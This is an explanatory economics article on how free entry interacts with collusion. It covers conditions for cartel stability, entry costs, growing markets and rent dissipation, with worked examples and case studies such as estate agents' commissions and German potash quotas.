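# Entry and the number of firms in collusive industries

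## What is collusion, and why is the number of firms not fixed?

Rival firms collude when they keep competition weaker than it would be if each acted alone. Usually they hold prices up, but they may also limit output, divide customers or territories, or settle in advance who will win a contract. A cartel is a group of firms that collude by explicit agreement. The agreement may be informal, according to the Organization of American States' dictionary of trade terms.

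Firms can also collude without agreeing on anything. Each may keep its price high because it expects the others to keep theirs high and to retaliate if it cuts its own. Economists call this tacit collusion. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, note that it needs no communication between the firms, and that it is called collusion because the resulting prices can look much like a cartel's.

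Harrington (2006) studied about twenty European Commission decisions for *How Do Cartels Operate?*, the best short guide to what cartels do in practice. Nearly all of the cartels agreed on a price and a way of sharing out sales. The makers of vitamin B5, for instance, raised their list price from 29.50 to 36.50 German marks between October 1991 and April 1993. The auction houses Christie's and Sotheby's replaced negotiable seller commissions with a fixed schedule. Harrington warns that he could study only cartels that the authorities had caught, which may be the less competent ones. He also thinks explicit cartels must achieve something that tacit collusion does not, since their members risk fines every time they meet.

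### What holds colluding firms together

When collusion works, an industry of n firms earns a total profit of Π per period. If the firms are alike and share this profit equally, each earns Π/n.

Suppose four firms make the same product at the same cost, and that Π is €100 million a year. Each earns €25 million. Customers buy from whoever is cheapest, so a firm that undercuts the agreed price by a cent can sell to all of them until its rivals react. If they take a year to react, the firm earns almost the whole €100 million, about €75 million more than it would have earned by keeping to the agreement. All four firms face this temptation, and a cartel usually cannot enforce its agreement in court.

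Firms keep to the agreement because they would lose profit later if they broke it. In the simplest form of retaliation, the other firms stop colluding, and the price falls to cost and stays there. Retaliation can also be harsher. In the cartel for lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed, the Korean firm Sewon wanted its allocation raised from 37,000 to 50,000 tons. According to Harrington, the American producer ADM (Archer Daniels Midland) threatened to push the US price down to $1.30 a kilogram, when Sewon was aiming for $2.20, and to sell five times as much in Korea. Sewon complied after the Japanese member Ajinomoto also threatened an anti-dumping complaint in Europe.

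A threat like this works only if it would hurt enough and the other firms would carry it out. The second condition is harder to check because a price war also costs the firms that wage it.

The weight a firm gives to lost future profit depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit received next period and lies between 0 and 1. If δ depends only on the interest rate, and that rate is 5% a year, δ is about 0.95 for a one-year period. It is lower if rivals take longer to notice a price cut and respond, or if the firms doubt that the market will last. A member of the four-firm cartel that undercuts the agreed price gives up €25 million a year for ever, starting next year. With a rather low δ of 0.78, that lost profit is worth about €89 million today. That is more than the €75 million the firm would gain by undercutting, so it keeps to the agreed price.

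The familiar result is that collusion gets harder as n rises, mainly because each firm has a smaller share of the market, and so has less to lose if collusion collapses and more to gain by taking the whole market. More firms also have to agree on a price and a division of the market. Polo adds, in the handbook chapter *Entry games and free entry equilibria*, that a larger group may take longer to monitor, which gives a cheating firm more time.

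Coleff and Rubbini (2025), however, argue that under broad conditions the incentive to collude can increase with the number of firms, because competitive profits fall faster than collusive ones. That cannot happen in the example above, where competition leaves no profit whatever the number of firms. It does happen in the textbook model in which firms choose quantities and demand is linear. Polo's formulas for that model imply that a firm earns 1.56 times as much by colluding as by competing when there are four firms, and 1.8 times as much when there are five. But they also imply that the lowest discount factor at which full collusion holds rises from 0.61 to 0.64, so in this model at least, collusion becomes harder to sustain as the number of firms grows, even though the incentive to collude increases.

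### From profit to entry

All of this takes the number of firms, n, as given. Ivaldi and colleagues say in a footnote that their result holds other factors constant, whereas the number of firms is endogenous, meaning that industry conditions determine it. Those conditions include the profits that collusion protects.

The sunk cost of entry, K, is what a firm must spend to enter and cannot recover if it leaves. The cost of a specialised plant with no resale value is sunk, whereas a firm can recover most of the cost of a delivery van by selling it. It is often easier to work with the per-period equivalent of K, k = (1 − δ)K. Free entry means that any firm may join an industry by paying the cost of entry, and does so while it expects to earn that cost back. Entry stops when one more firm would fail to recover K.

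Suppose a fifth firm is considering entering the four-firm cartel's market, and K is €60 million, or about €13 million a year at a discount factor of 0.78. If the four firms were competing, price would equal cost and no outsider would pay to enter. Because they are colluding, the newcomer can hope for a fifth of Π, or €20 million a year, so it builds the plant. The table shows how its entry changes each member's incentives, assuming that it joins the cartel and Π stays the same.

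| € million | Four firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's yearly share of Π | 25 (25%) | 20 (20%) |
| One year's profit for a firm that undercuts | 100 | 100 |
| Gain over its normal share | 75 | 80 |
| Value today of the future shares it gives up | 89 | 71 |

Once the profits from collusion attract a fifth firm, a firm that undercuts the others still takes €100 million, but it sacrifices a smaller share to get it and has less to lose later. The threat that collusion would collapse was enough to prevent undercutting with four firms, but it is not enough with five, so a firm cuts its price and the collusion ends.

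This simplest version of the circle leaves out the newcomer's ability to foresee the collapse. A firm that foresaw it would not have spent the €60 million, so whether collusion can survive free entry depends on K as well as on patience.

The prospect of entry can also undermine collusion before any new firm arrives. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that if new firms are likely to enter and compete profits away whatever the colluding firms do, those firms have less future profit to lose by undercutting each other, while the immediate gain from undercutting is as large as ever. They also mention hit-and-run entry, in which a firm enters, undercuts the colluding firms until they react, and then leaves.

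Holding n fixed can give a prediction the wrong sign. For example, with a fixed set of firms, market growth helps collusion because future profits are large compared with what a firm could gain by cheating today. Courts and the European Commission, however, have often treated growth as an obstacle to collusion. Ivaldi and colleagues suggest this may be because growing markets are easier to enter. The effect of new firms may outweigh the direct effect of growth where barriers to entry are low, but growth probably helps the colluding firms where barriers are high, for example because of patents.

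Economists have been slow to model the feedback between collusion and entry, in which collusion raises the price, the higher price attracts entrants, and the entrants affect the cartel. Vasconcelos (2004), in *Entry Effects on Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, added entry to a standard model of collusion and tested it on a nineteenth-century American railway cartel. In that model, cooperation is less stable when entry costs are low, and the railway evidence supported the model's predictions. Zhao (2016), in *Endogenous Cartel Formation with Free Market Entry and Firm Heterogeneity*, describes the feedback explicitly and writes that, as far as Zhao knows, the cartel literature had not yet treated entry as endogenous, which slightly understates the earlier work.

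### Three things called entry

People who write about cartels use "entry" loosely, for three events with different effects.

A new firm may pay K and start production, which raises the number of firms in the industry by one. Monsanto did this when it began selling a liquid form of methionine, another feed additive, in competition with an existing cartel. Prices then fell steeply, by 30% according to one cartel member, but Monsanto's entry cannot explain the whole fall, because a Japanese producer, Sumitomo, had stopped taking part in the cartel at about the same time.

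A firm already in the market but outside the cartel may expand. The number of firms, n, is then unchanged, but the colluding firms have less to share because they lose customers to the outsider. The citric acid cartel's share of world output fell from 70% to 52% between 1992 and 1994 as Chinese producers grew. Chinese firms also expanded in vitamin C, and Harrington thinks they were likely responding to the high price that collusion had produced. If so, collusion encouraged the expansion that took customers from the cartel, though he infers this from the sequence of events and does not measure it.

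An existing firm outside the cartel may also join it. The number of firms in the industry stays the same, but more of them share the collusive profit. There may also be more profit to share, because the agreement covers more of the industry's sales. In lysine, ADM first entered as an independent producer, and Zhao reports that its entry cut the average US price from $1.32 to $0.68 a pound. The cartel later brought ADM in. The fifth firm in the table enters the industry and joins the cartel at the same time, which simplifies the arithmetic, but most newcomers don't do this.

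A firm may stay out of a profitable cartel because it can sell at the cartel's price without holding back its own output. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) studies an industry of identical firms in which some form a cartel and set the price, while the rest sell as much as they like at that price. In this setting, the outsiders always earn more than the members. The economist George Stigler had noticed the same thing about mergers in 1950, when he wrote that a promoter could expect "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation" from each firm.

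d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that a cartel can last when the number of firms is finite, because a member that leaves lowers the price for itself as well as for everyone else. In their numerical example, the only stable cartel has three members, however many firms are outside it. When the example is worked out for five firms, each of the three members earns about 10% more than under competition, and each of the two outsiders earns about 21% more. A member would earn only 8.5% more than under competition if it left, and an outsider only 19% more if it joined, so neither has a reason to switch.

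Firms outside a cartel can be large. Powerpipe, a Swedish maker of district heating pipes, was the only major producer outside its industry's cartel. Zhao offers a possible theoretical explanation for such cases. Cartels often set sales quotas in proportion to capacity, so members build excess capacity to claim bigger quotas, and the most efficient firms may do better by staying out of that contest.

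The 1983 model shows which firms will collude, but it fixes the total number of firms, so no new firm can enter to benefit from the high price. von Auer and Pham (2023), in *Imperfect Collusion On Surveilled Markets With Free Entry*, give three conditions for a collusive industry to be in equilibrium when the number of firms can change: no cartel member wants to cheat, no firm wants to join or leave the cartel, and no firm wants to enter or leave the industry. They find that earlier models of this type, in which a cartel moves first and outsiders follow, omit the last condition.

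## When can collusion survive free entry?

Past a certain number of firms, each member of a collusive industry gains more by undercutting the agreed price than by keeping to it. If anyone may join the industry, firms enter until one more could not earn back the cost of entry. Collusion survives if entry stops before the industry grows so large that undercutting pays.

Both limits are easy to find when the firms are identical and sell the same good. In a cartel of n firms, each earns Π/n per period for as long as the collusion lasts. One unit of profit in this period and every later one is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). A place in the cartel is therefore worth

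Π / (n(1 − δ)).

A member that undercuts the others takes Π once and earns nothing afterwards, so it keeps to the agreed price if

Π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ Π, which means n ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

Polo reaches this result, as do Ivaldi and colleagues. Π cancels out because higher cartel profits increase what a member can gain by cheating and what it can lose by cheating in the same proportion.

Now let new firms enter, and suppose that each expects an equal share from the day it arrives. The nth firm enters if a place in an n-firm cartel is worth at least what it costs:

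Π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ K, which means n ≤ Π / ((1 − δ)K).

The limit on entry is no higher than the limit on collusion if K ≥ Π, meaning that the sunk cost of entry is at least as large as one period's profit for the whole industry.

Suppose that Π is €120 million a year and δ is 0.9, so at most ten firms can collude.

| Number of firms | Value of a place in the cartel (€ million) | Profit from undercutting once (€ million) |
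|---|---|---|
| 8 | 150 | 120 |
| 10 | 120 | 120 |
| 12 | 100 | 120 |

If K is €150 million, the eighth firm just recovers its entry cost and a ninth would not, so entry stops at eight. A member that undercut the others would give up a place worth €150 million to gain €120 million, so the collusion holds. If K is €100 million, entry would continue until there were twelve firms. But once there are eleven, a place is worth less than €120 million, so the members undercut each other and the collusion fails. In the earlier example, the four-firm cartel broke up when a fifth firm joined for the same reason: K was €60 million, less than the Π of €100 million.

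The discount factor drops out because its two effects offset each other. More patient firms can sustain a larger cartel, but they also value a place in it more, so more of them enter. If δ were 0.95 instead of 0.9, twenty firms could collude, but with K at €100 million, twenty-four would enter.

### Hit-and-run entry

Free entry pushes the value of a place in the cartel down towards the entry cost K, since any outsider can join by paying K. A member that undercuts its partners therefore gives up a place worth about K for a one-time profit of Π.

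A hit-and-run entrant also pays K and takes Π once. If K is €100 million, it gains 120 − 100 = €20 million, and if K is €150 million, it loses €30 million. Hit-and-run entry is therefore no longer profitable at the same point, when K reaches Π, and the discount factor again makes no difference.

The two tests can give slightly different results because an industry can't contain a fraction of a firm. If K is €110 million, firms that mean to stay stop entering at ten, because a place in an eleven-firm cartel is worth only €109 million. Ten firms can just sustain collusion, but a hit-and-run entrant would still make €10 million.

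Colluding firms may not know whether an outsider will enter. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two incumbents facing an outsider that may appear in any later period, sell at cost for that period and leave. Without this threat, the incumbents can collude if their discount factor is at least 0.5. If the chance of entry in each period is 50%, the minimum rises to about 0.67, and it approaches 1 as entry becomes certain.

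### How long is a period?

In these formulas a period is the time the other firms take to react to a price cut, which need not be a year, and Π is what the industry earns in that time. If the firms in the example reacted within a month, an undercutting firm could gain only about €10 million, and an entry cost of €100 million would easily protect the cartel. If they took two years, the undercutting firm could gain 120 + 0.9 × 120 = €228 million, and even an entry cost of €150 million would be too low.

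The test compares the sunk cost of entry with the profit at stake before anyone can respond. Slow detection, long contracts and rare, large orders all lengthen that period. Buyers can exploit this. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the US government has bought vaccines in bulk, which makes each auction more valuable to win and delays the next one, when the losers could retaliate.

### The assumptions behind the test

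The condition K ≥ Π depends on a rather special set of assumptions:

- All firms have the same constant unit cost, and any of them could supply the whole market.
- A tiny price cut wins every customer, and the other firms are certain to notice it after one period.
- Once they notice, the price stays at cost for ever.
- Demand is constant, and the cartel charges the same price however many members it has.
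- Members share profit equally, and a newcomer gets its full share at once.
- An entrant does not consider whether its own arrival will end the collusion.

The assumption that one price cut wins the whole market matters a great deal. If firms choose quantities and demand is linear, a firm that cheats by producing more also lowers the price of everything it sells. With twelve firms and a Π of €120 million, its profit in the year it cheats is about €35 million. By Polo's formula, 33 firms can collude at a discount factor of 0.9, and an entry cost of about €35 million would stop entry before there are too many firms to collude. The general idea still holds, but the required entry cost is less than a third of what it is when one price cut wins the whole market.

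Limited capacity can reverse the effect of additional firms. Brock and Scheinkman (1981), in *Price-Setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints*, point out that a price war is a weak threat when the industry has little spare capacity, because the firms can't produce enough to push the price down far. Suppose that demand is linear and each firm can supply a tenth of what customers would buy at a price equal to cost, so that five firms can produce everything the cartel wants to sell. In their model, six firms can then sustain the full cartel price only if δ is at least 0.83. Nine firms need only 0.56, because the price would fall close to cost if they all produced at full capacity. Eventually, adding firms makes collusion harder again, and twenty firms need 0.75.

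Brock and Scheinkman illustrate the point with doctors who collude on fees and can move freely to Los Angeles or Chicago. Bad weather makes Chicago more expensive to set up in, so more doctors settle in Los Angeles. They have more idle hours there, which makes a price war a greater threat, so their fees can be higher than in Chicago. In such an industry, lowering the cost of entry could strengthen collusion over some range.

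Firms may also have to pay for entry more than once, much as an airline pays for gates and routes. In *Full Collusion with Entry and Incomplete Information* (Patra and Sekiguchi, 2021), two firms each decide every period whether to pay to enter. Each privately learns how well placed it is that period. Under full collusion, they share this information and only the better-placed firm enters. A higher entry cost makes the condition for full collusion easier to meet, as in the simple model, but leaves less profit to share.

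### An entrant that looks ahead

The last assumption on the list is the hardest to defend. In the price-setting example with K at €100 million and ten firms already colluding, an eleventh firm would end the collusion. A far-sighted firm would therefore not pay to enter, even though a place in the existing cartel is worth €120 million.

The entrant's decision depends on how quickly the ten firms can respond. If their prices stay up for a year after it arrives, it can still make its €20 million by hit-and-run, but if they cut prices before it has sold anything, it loses its whole investment. Kleit and Coate (1991), in *Are Judges Smarter Than Economists?*, call the cartel's price a "mirage" for the entrant because it disappears on arrival. If the ten firms can respond that quickly, even a small sunk cost would deter entry, and they could go on earning more than they needed to recover K.

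This case seems more realistic when entry requires a new factory. Cartel members can usually see a factory long before it ships anything, whereas a member's secret discount may go unnoticed for months. Hit-and-run entry is more plausible for a firm that already makes something similar and can switch quickly.

Kleit and Coate, then economists at the US Federal Trade Commission, were puzzled that American judges nevertheless took the threat of entry seriously. In a 1990 merger case, for example, Judge Clarence Thomas wrote that the threat could stimulate competition even if no firm ever entered. The theory of contestable markets supports this view only if sunk costs are zero, and Kleit and Coate doubted that they often are.

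One explanation is that large buyers can make entry worthwhile by agreeing in advance to compensate the entrant for its losses after the price falls. The buyers may gain from this because they pay the lower price too. In one calculation, five equal firms are unsure what entry would cost, and the buyers willing to sponsor an entrant make a fifth of all purchases. The firms keep the price at the competitive level as long as the highest entry cost they think possible is no more than about 30% above the lowest. If the range is wider, they raise the price and risk entry.

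### Full partners, junior partners or competition

In the price-setting example, a cartel of ten firms could not admit an eleventh, because eleven firms could not collude. A smaller cartel can choose whether to admit an entrant, and a firm's decision to enter depends on what it expects the cartel to do.

This is clearer in the quantity-setting version, because firms there still earn something when they compete. With Π still at €120 million, δ at 0.9 and K at €100 million (equivalent to €10 million a year), each of five competing firms earns €13.3 million a year, but each of six would earn only €9.8 million. Without collusion, entry therefore stops at five firms. If firms collude and admit every newcomer on equal terms, entry continues until there are twelve, each earning €10 million a year, which just covers the entry cost.

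Vasconcelos, in *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets* (2008), describes Harrington's 1991 model of collusion under free entry. In that model, colluding firms either make an entrant a full member of the cartel immediately or give up collusion and compete. Suppose five firms are colluding in the example, and everyone expects them to compete if a sixth enters. The sixth would earn too little to cover its costs, so it stays out, and the five earn €24 million each. If everyone expects the sixth to become a full member, it enters, and others follow until there are twelve. The same entry cost can therefore support either a small, very profitable cartel or a large, barely profitable one.

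The first outcome depends on a threat that the five would regret carrying out. If a sixth firm entered, they would earn €20 million each by including it and only €9.8 million by competing, so an outsider that doubted their resolve would enter. Vasconcelos gives two more reasons to expect incumbents to share. Established firms usually make room for entrants in growing markets, and an excluded firm has a strong incentive to report the cartel to the authorities. Harrington answers that a punishment can become an industry norm, which firms hesitate to abandon once it appears to work.

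*Sustainable Collusion in Oligopoly with Free Entry* (Friedman and Thisse, 1994) presents a model that does not need such a threat. The colluding firms do not block entry, but an entrant at first earns only a little more than it would under competition. Its output then rises gradually until it earns as much as the incumbents.

This keeps the cartel's high profits from attracting more firms than competition would have supported. In the example, at most five firms enter, and they can still share €120 million a year. In the long run each earns €24 million a year, well above the €10 million needed to cover the cost of entry. Friedman and Thisse thus show that free entry need not eliminate collusive profit, provided that entrants have to wait for their share of it.

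Correia-da-Silva, Pinho and Vasconcelos (2014), in *How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?*, find that a junior partner, whose share rises gradually, is most tempted to cheat in the period when it enters, because its share is then smallest. They suggest that the cartel would do better to give the entrant a constant share with the same total value, which would be easier to sustain and would attract entry no sooner. In their model there seems to be no reason to raise the share gradually, although incumbents prefer that to giving the entrant an equal share at once.

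### Growing markets

The analysis so far assumes a market of constant size, in which a firm either enters immediately or stays out. But a growing market that is too small for another firm today may have room for one in a few years.

The issue arose when Airtours, a British package holiday company, tried to buy its rival First Choice. The European Commission blocked the merger in 1999, partly because it thought slow growth and high barriers to entry would help the three remaining large operators collude. In 2002 the European Court of First Instance overturned the decision. It found that the market had grown strongly and that new firms could enter without much difficulty.

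Vasconcelos built a model to find out when the harm from entry outweighs the direct benefit of market growth to a cartel. Two incumbents choose quantities in a market that grows at a steady rate, and one outsider chooses when to enter at a cost of K. If the incumbents are colluding when the outsider enters, it becomes a full partner in the cartel. If either incumbent cheats, they compete from then on.

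In an example that fits the model, full collusion would earn €120 million in the first year, and this grows by 5% a year. The discount factor is 0.8 and K is €205 million, or €41 million a year. The outsider enters once its yearly profit would cover that €41 million. If it expects an equal share in a cartel, it enters after one year, when a third of the collusive profit reaches €42 million. If it expects competition, its profit would be three-quarters as large, and it waits seven years.

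The incumbents therefore have an unusual reason to stop colluding. In the first year's market, each earns €60 million if the two collude and €53 million if they compete. If they collude with the entrant as well, each earns only €40 million. An incumbent that cheats in the first year gains a little immediately. The competition that follows, which is meant to punish the cheating, postpones entry by six years, and during that time both firms earn more than they would in a three-firm cartel. The cheating firm starts to lose from the punishment only once the entrant arrives. Altogether, cheating is worth €304 million to the firm and keeping to the agreement is worth €270 million, so the two cannot collude before entry.

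The firms could have colluded after entry. In this model, three firms can sustain full collusion if the discount factor multiplied by the growth factor is at least 4/7, or about 0.57, and in the example it is 0.84. The two firms fail to collude before entry only because the third has not yet arrived. If entry were further away, collusion would also fail in earlier years, because firms that know their agreement will fail in the last year before entry have no reason to keep it the year before. Vasconcelos finds that full collusion before entry is possible only if the market grows fast enough and firms are patient enough for the distant future to outweigh the gain from delay.

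This result depends on how firms punish cheating, as Vasconcelos later showed with Correia-da-Silva and Pinho. They allow much harsher penalties, such as flooding the market for a period and making the cheat compensate the others. A cheating firm then loses everything it would have gained from delaying entry, and collusion becomes easier before entry than after it. Collusion requires a growth-adjusted discount factor of at least 3/19 before entry and 1/4 afterwards. However, the harsher penalties require more coordination, and Vasconcelos had defended the milder ones in 2008 because firms can easily understand them.

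Correia-da-Silva and colleagues also found that incumbents may prefer not to collude at all, even when they could. This result does not depend on the penalties. The table applies their formulas to the same example.

| What the two incumbents do | When the outsider enters | Value to each incumbent (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Collude and give it an equal share | After 1 year | 270 |
| Compete throughout | After 7 years | 290 |
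| Collude until it enters, then compete | After 7 years | 320 |
| Collude and threaten a ruinous price war | Never | 375 |

Competing is worth €20 million more to each incumbent than colluding and sharing, because the outsider enters six years earlier if it expects a share. The incumbents would do better still by promising to stop colluding when it arrives, or by threatening to ruin it, but either plan works only if the outsider believes it. Once the outsider had paid K, the incumbents would earn more by letting it join the collusion. If it knew they would do so, it would enter after one year.

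Incumbents prefer competition only if competing delays entry and two competing firms each earn more than each member of a three-firm cartel. The second condition fails in the price-setting model at the start of this section, where competing firms earn no profit.

The evidence on growth is mixed. Correia-da-Silva and colleagues cite one study that found export cartels to be more common in growing American industries, and another that found slow-growing firms to have more reason to collude. A third, by George Symeonidis, found that collusion was easiest to sustain with moderate growth, and harder in markets that were stagnant, declining or growing fast. We would expect this pattern if growth helps a cartel until it starts to attract entrants. The pattern fits less well with the prediction that very fast growth makes collusion possible again, but the model behind that prediction has only one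 outsider, and a fast-growing market may attract many.

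## What happens when prices are held up and anyone may enter?

When collusion survives free entry, an industry ends up with more firms than competition would have supported, sometimes many more. The costs of the extra firms reduce the profit that attracted them.

### One, ten or fifty firms

*Market Structure* (Sutton, 2007) reviews research on why some industries have a few large firms and others have many small ones. A comparison from Sutton's earlier work holds the market and the cost of entry fixed and varies only how hard the firms compete.

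Suppose customers spend a total of S = 100 a year on a product at any price up to a ceiling, above which they buy nothing. If the price doubles within that range, they buy half as much (unit-elastic demand). The ceiling is twice the cost of making a unit, and the entry cost k is 1 a year.

If firms compete fiercely on price, a second firm's entry would drive the price down to cost, leaving neither firm any profit to cover its entry cost. So only one firm enters, and it charges the ceiling price.

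In Cournot competition, firms choose their quantities independently and the price adjusts until customers buy the total. Selling an extra unit earns a firm the going price but slightly lowers the price of its other units. With n equal firms and this kind of demand, that loss equals 1/n of the price, so each firm expands until its margin falls to 1/n of the price. Its profit is therefore 1/n of its sales of S/n, or S/n². Entry stops when S/n² = k, which happens at ten firms.

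If the firms collude to charge the ceiling price, half of what customers spend is profit. With n firms, each earns 50/n, and entry continues until there are fifty firms.

| How firms behave | Firms | Margin (% of price) | Industry profit before entry costs | Total entry costs | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fierce price competition | 1 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| Cournot competition | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
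| Collusion | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The fifty colluding firms earn a profit of 50 a year by keeping prices up, but they spend all of it on the costs of being in the industry. Economists call this rent dissipation. Customers pay the fifty firms the same price they would pay the single firm, so a large number of firms is poor evidence that an industry is competitive.

Collusion also makes the number of firms more sensitive to the cost of entry. If k fell by half, the number of Cournot firms would rise only from ten to fourteen, because each newcomer pushes down the margin as well as taking a share of sales. The number of colluding firms would double to a hundred.

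By the test in the previous section, even fifty firms can collude at a yearly discount factor of 0.95 if they notice and respond to a price cut within about four months. The comparison treats the entry cost as fixed, although in some industries firms raise it themselves by spending more on advertising or research.

### Why the extra firms are a waste

In 1986 the economists Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston showed that free entry can bring in too many firms even when nobody colludes. Polo sets out the argument for firms that make the same product and choose quantities. Imagine a planner who can decide how many firms enter but cannot control what they do afterwards, and who gives buyers' gains and firms' profits equal weight. One more firm changes the total by

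W′(n) = [π(n) − k] + n(P − c) × dq/dn.

Here π(n) is a firm's yearly profit before its entry cost, P is the price, c is the cost of making a unit and q is each firm's output. The bracketed term is the newcomer's net profit. The other term is negative because each existing firm sells less when another enters, and loses the margin P − c on every unit it no longer sells. The fall in price does not appear in the formula because buyers gain exactly what firms lose from it.

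Firms keep entering until the term in brackets is zero. Only the negative term then remains, so the last firm to enter makes society worse off. Mankiw and Whinston called the cause business stealing. An entrant counts the customers it takes from other firms as a gain, even though those firms were already serving them.

In the Cournot version of the example, the best number of firms is five, but ten enter. With five firms, the price would be 1.25 times unit cost instead of 1.11 times, but the saving in entry costs would more than make up for the lost sales.

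Collusion makes the waste larger. If the price stays at the ceiling, a newcomer adds nothing to total sales and takes everything it earns from other firms. The formula then reduces to −k, so the whole entry cost is a loss. One firm could have served the same customers at the same price, so the other forty-nine are unnecessary.

In the example, society is about 59 a year worse off with fifty colluding firms than with ten competing ones. The entry costs of the forty additional firms make up 40 of that. Economists usually leave these costs out when they measure the harm from a cartel and count only the sales lost because the price is too high.

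The argument that too many firms enter is weaker when products differ. A new firm then gives buyers another choice, but it usually cannot charge them the full value of that choice. Polo notes that this effect works in the opposite direction to business stealing, so there may be too many firms or too few. In a well-known model by Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz, too few firms enter. Excess entry also disappears as the entry cost shrinks towards zero.

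Janjgava (2013), in *Free Entry and Social Efficiency under Unknown Demand Parameters*, makes a different objection, that if a government restricted entry to avoid the waste, the few remaining firms might collude more easily. In Janjgava's model, firms know neither the demand for their product nor how much their rivals produce, and they learn from the market price. Sometimes they begin to cut output together without any agreement. In the simulations, the price repeatedly climbs towards the collusive level when there are ten firms but stays near the competitive level when there are sixty-seven. More firms therefore bring a benefit that Mankiw and Whinston left out. Janjgava finds that free entry produces the right number of firms where entry costs are low.

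This objection matters only if additional firms eventually bring the price down. In the United States, the number of estate agents grew but the commission rate hardly moved.

### Estate agents

For decades, American estate agents typically charged about 6% of the price of a house, in both cheap and expensive cities. In *Applied Competitive Analysis*, an MIT lecture note, Autor finds this hard to explain except by collusion. Agents could see the commissions rivals offered in a shared database of listings, and he suggests that they may have penalised those who gave discounts.

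A percentage commission rises with house prices, even if selling a house takes no more work. Suppose a town needs 300 agents, who share $12 million a year in commissions, or $40,000 each. If house prices doubled and the number of agents stayed the same, each would earn $80,000. Sellers would be worse off, but Autor points out that this would only be a transfer from sellers to agents.

The waste begins when people leave other work to become agents. Suppose a hundred do so, which brings earnings down to $60,000 per agent. The same houses are sold, and sellers still pay $24 million. The newcomers receive $6 million of this, but society loses the work or leisure they gave up, which is worth about $5 million if its value ranges from $40,000 to $60,000 per person. The original agents each still earn $20,000 more than they did before the boom.

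If plenty of equally good agents were available at $40,000, more would enter until there were 600. The original agents would then gain nothing, and the entire $12 million increase in commissions would be wasted. The amount of profit that disappears therefore depends on how many outsiders can do the job as cheaply as the existing agents.

*Can Free Entry be Inefficient?* (Hsieh and Moretti 2002), published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2003, tested this idea on American cities. The study compared each of 282 metropolitan areas with itself over time. It used only the differences in housing costs that came from the price of land, so that larger or better houses would not distort the results. *The Tragedy of the Commission* (Hsieh 2005), a summary submitted to the US Department of Justice, gives some of the numbers. Boston and Minneapolis show the pattern clearly.

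| City and year | Cost of a house | Houses sold per agent | Value of sales per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 1980 | $100,000 | 6 | $600,000 |
| Boston, 1990 | $200,000 | 3.3 | $660,000 |
| Minneapolis, 1980 | $100,000 | 7 | $700,000 |
| Minneapolis, 1990 | $100,000 | 6.6 | $660,000 |

House prices doubled in Boston, but the average agent there sold little more than half as many houses as before. By 1990, in both cities, the average agent earned commission on the same value of sales. Across all the cities, Hsieh and Moretti found that when land became more expensive, the proportion of estate agents rose and each sold fewer houses per hour worked, while their real wage did not change.

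The additional agents spent much of their time looking for clients. Hsieh lists cold calls, door-to-door visits, notepads with the agent's picture and free pumpkins among their activities. Most of this moves business from one agent to another, and agents spend more time on it when they have more rivals. Using Athens, Georgia, as the benchmark, Hsieh estimated the waste in 1990 at $8.2 billion, about half of everything agents earned.

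Hsieh and Moretti could not rule out that agents in expensive cities also provided a better service, which would make some of this spending worthwhile. They found that buyers spent only slightly longer searching as prices rose, and that houses sold faster. The faster sales could reflect better service or just a market in which houses were easy to sell.

*The costs of free entry* (Barwick and Pathak, 2015), a later study, has more direct evidence on quality. It covers about 10,000 agents in the towns around Boston from 1998 to 2007. Beginners in Massachusetts needed only to take 24 hours of classes and pass a written exam. Between 1998 and 2005 the average sale price rose by half after inflation, and the number of agents also rose by half, from 3,840 to 5,763. Houses in towns with many competing agents were no more likely to sell and sold no faster. Listings by agents with one year of experience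 were 13% less likely to sell than those by agents with nine years or more, so entry probably lowered the average quality of service.

Barwick and Pathak also used agents' entry and exit decisions to estimate what the work cost them, including the income they could have earned elsewhere. Their preferred estimate is about 80% of an agent's revenue. The average agent received $63,300 in commissions. Barwick and Pathak calculate that this was only 6% more than the $59,700 the agent would have received if house prices had not risen.

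Barwick and Pathak's model also predicts that if commission rates had been halved, there would have been 40% fewer agents, each making 73% more sales. Society would have saved an amount equal to 23% of the industry's revenue. This estimate is less certain than the count of agents, partly because the data did not show what sellers' own agents charged, so Barwick and Pathak assumed a total commission of 5% everywhere.

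Entry seems to remove most, but perhaps not all, of the gain that real estate agents get from higher house prices. Hirsch, Macpherson and Qu (2022), in *Real Estate Agent Earnings and Local Housing Prices*, used American survey data from 1996 to 2021 and found that where houses cost 10% more, agents earned about 3% more and other workers about 2% more. With a fixed percentage commission, agents would have earned about 10% more if they had each sold as many houses in expensive cities as in cheap ones. These estimates are uncertain because about half the agents in the main survey did not report their earnings.

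### Quotas for new mines

A new estate agent has to find clients before earning the high commission, whereas a new German potash mine could get a share of sales from the cartel.

Potash is a salt used mainly as fertiliser, and before the First World War almost all of the world's supply came from Germany. In the 1880s the producers formed a syndicate that sold its members' potash and gave each member a quota. The owner of a new mine could threaten to sell independently, so the syndicate had good reason to offer the owner a quota too. Each quota granted this way made sinking another shaft more attractive. A 1910 law put the quotas under state control, but new mines could still obtain them.

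The number of mines grew from a handful around 1880 to well over a hundred by 1914. They could produce far more than the syndicate could sell at its price, so many of them worked well below capacity. After the war the industry closed many mines and transferred their quotas to better ones. This cut costs without reducing sales, which suggests that the extra mines had added little.

Even when no new firm enters, cartel members can waste money by building capacity to win larger quotas. If the members are identical and idle capacity costs nothing to maintain, Zhao's formulas imply that a cartel of m members keeps only 1/m of its margin over production costs. A cartel of five would spend four-fifths of that margin on capacity, only some of which it needs for production.

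Zhao also lets each firm decide whether to pay to enter, before it knows its production costs, and then whether to join the cartel or stay independent. Lower entry costs or higher demand lead less efficient firms to join the cartel. The high price can therefore support more firms, including less efficient ones.

### Members, outsiders and the total

Outsiders change the result because, unlike cartel members, they may sell enough to bring the price down. Von Auer and Pham solve for the number of members, the number of outsiders and the total at the same time.

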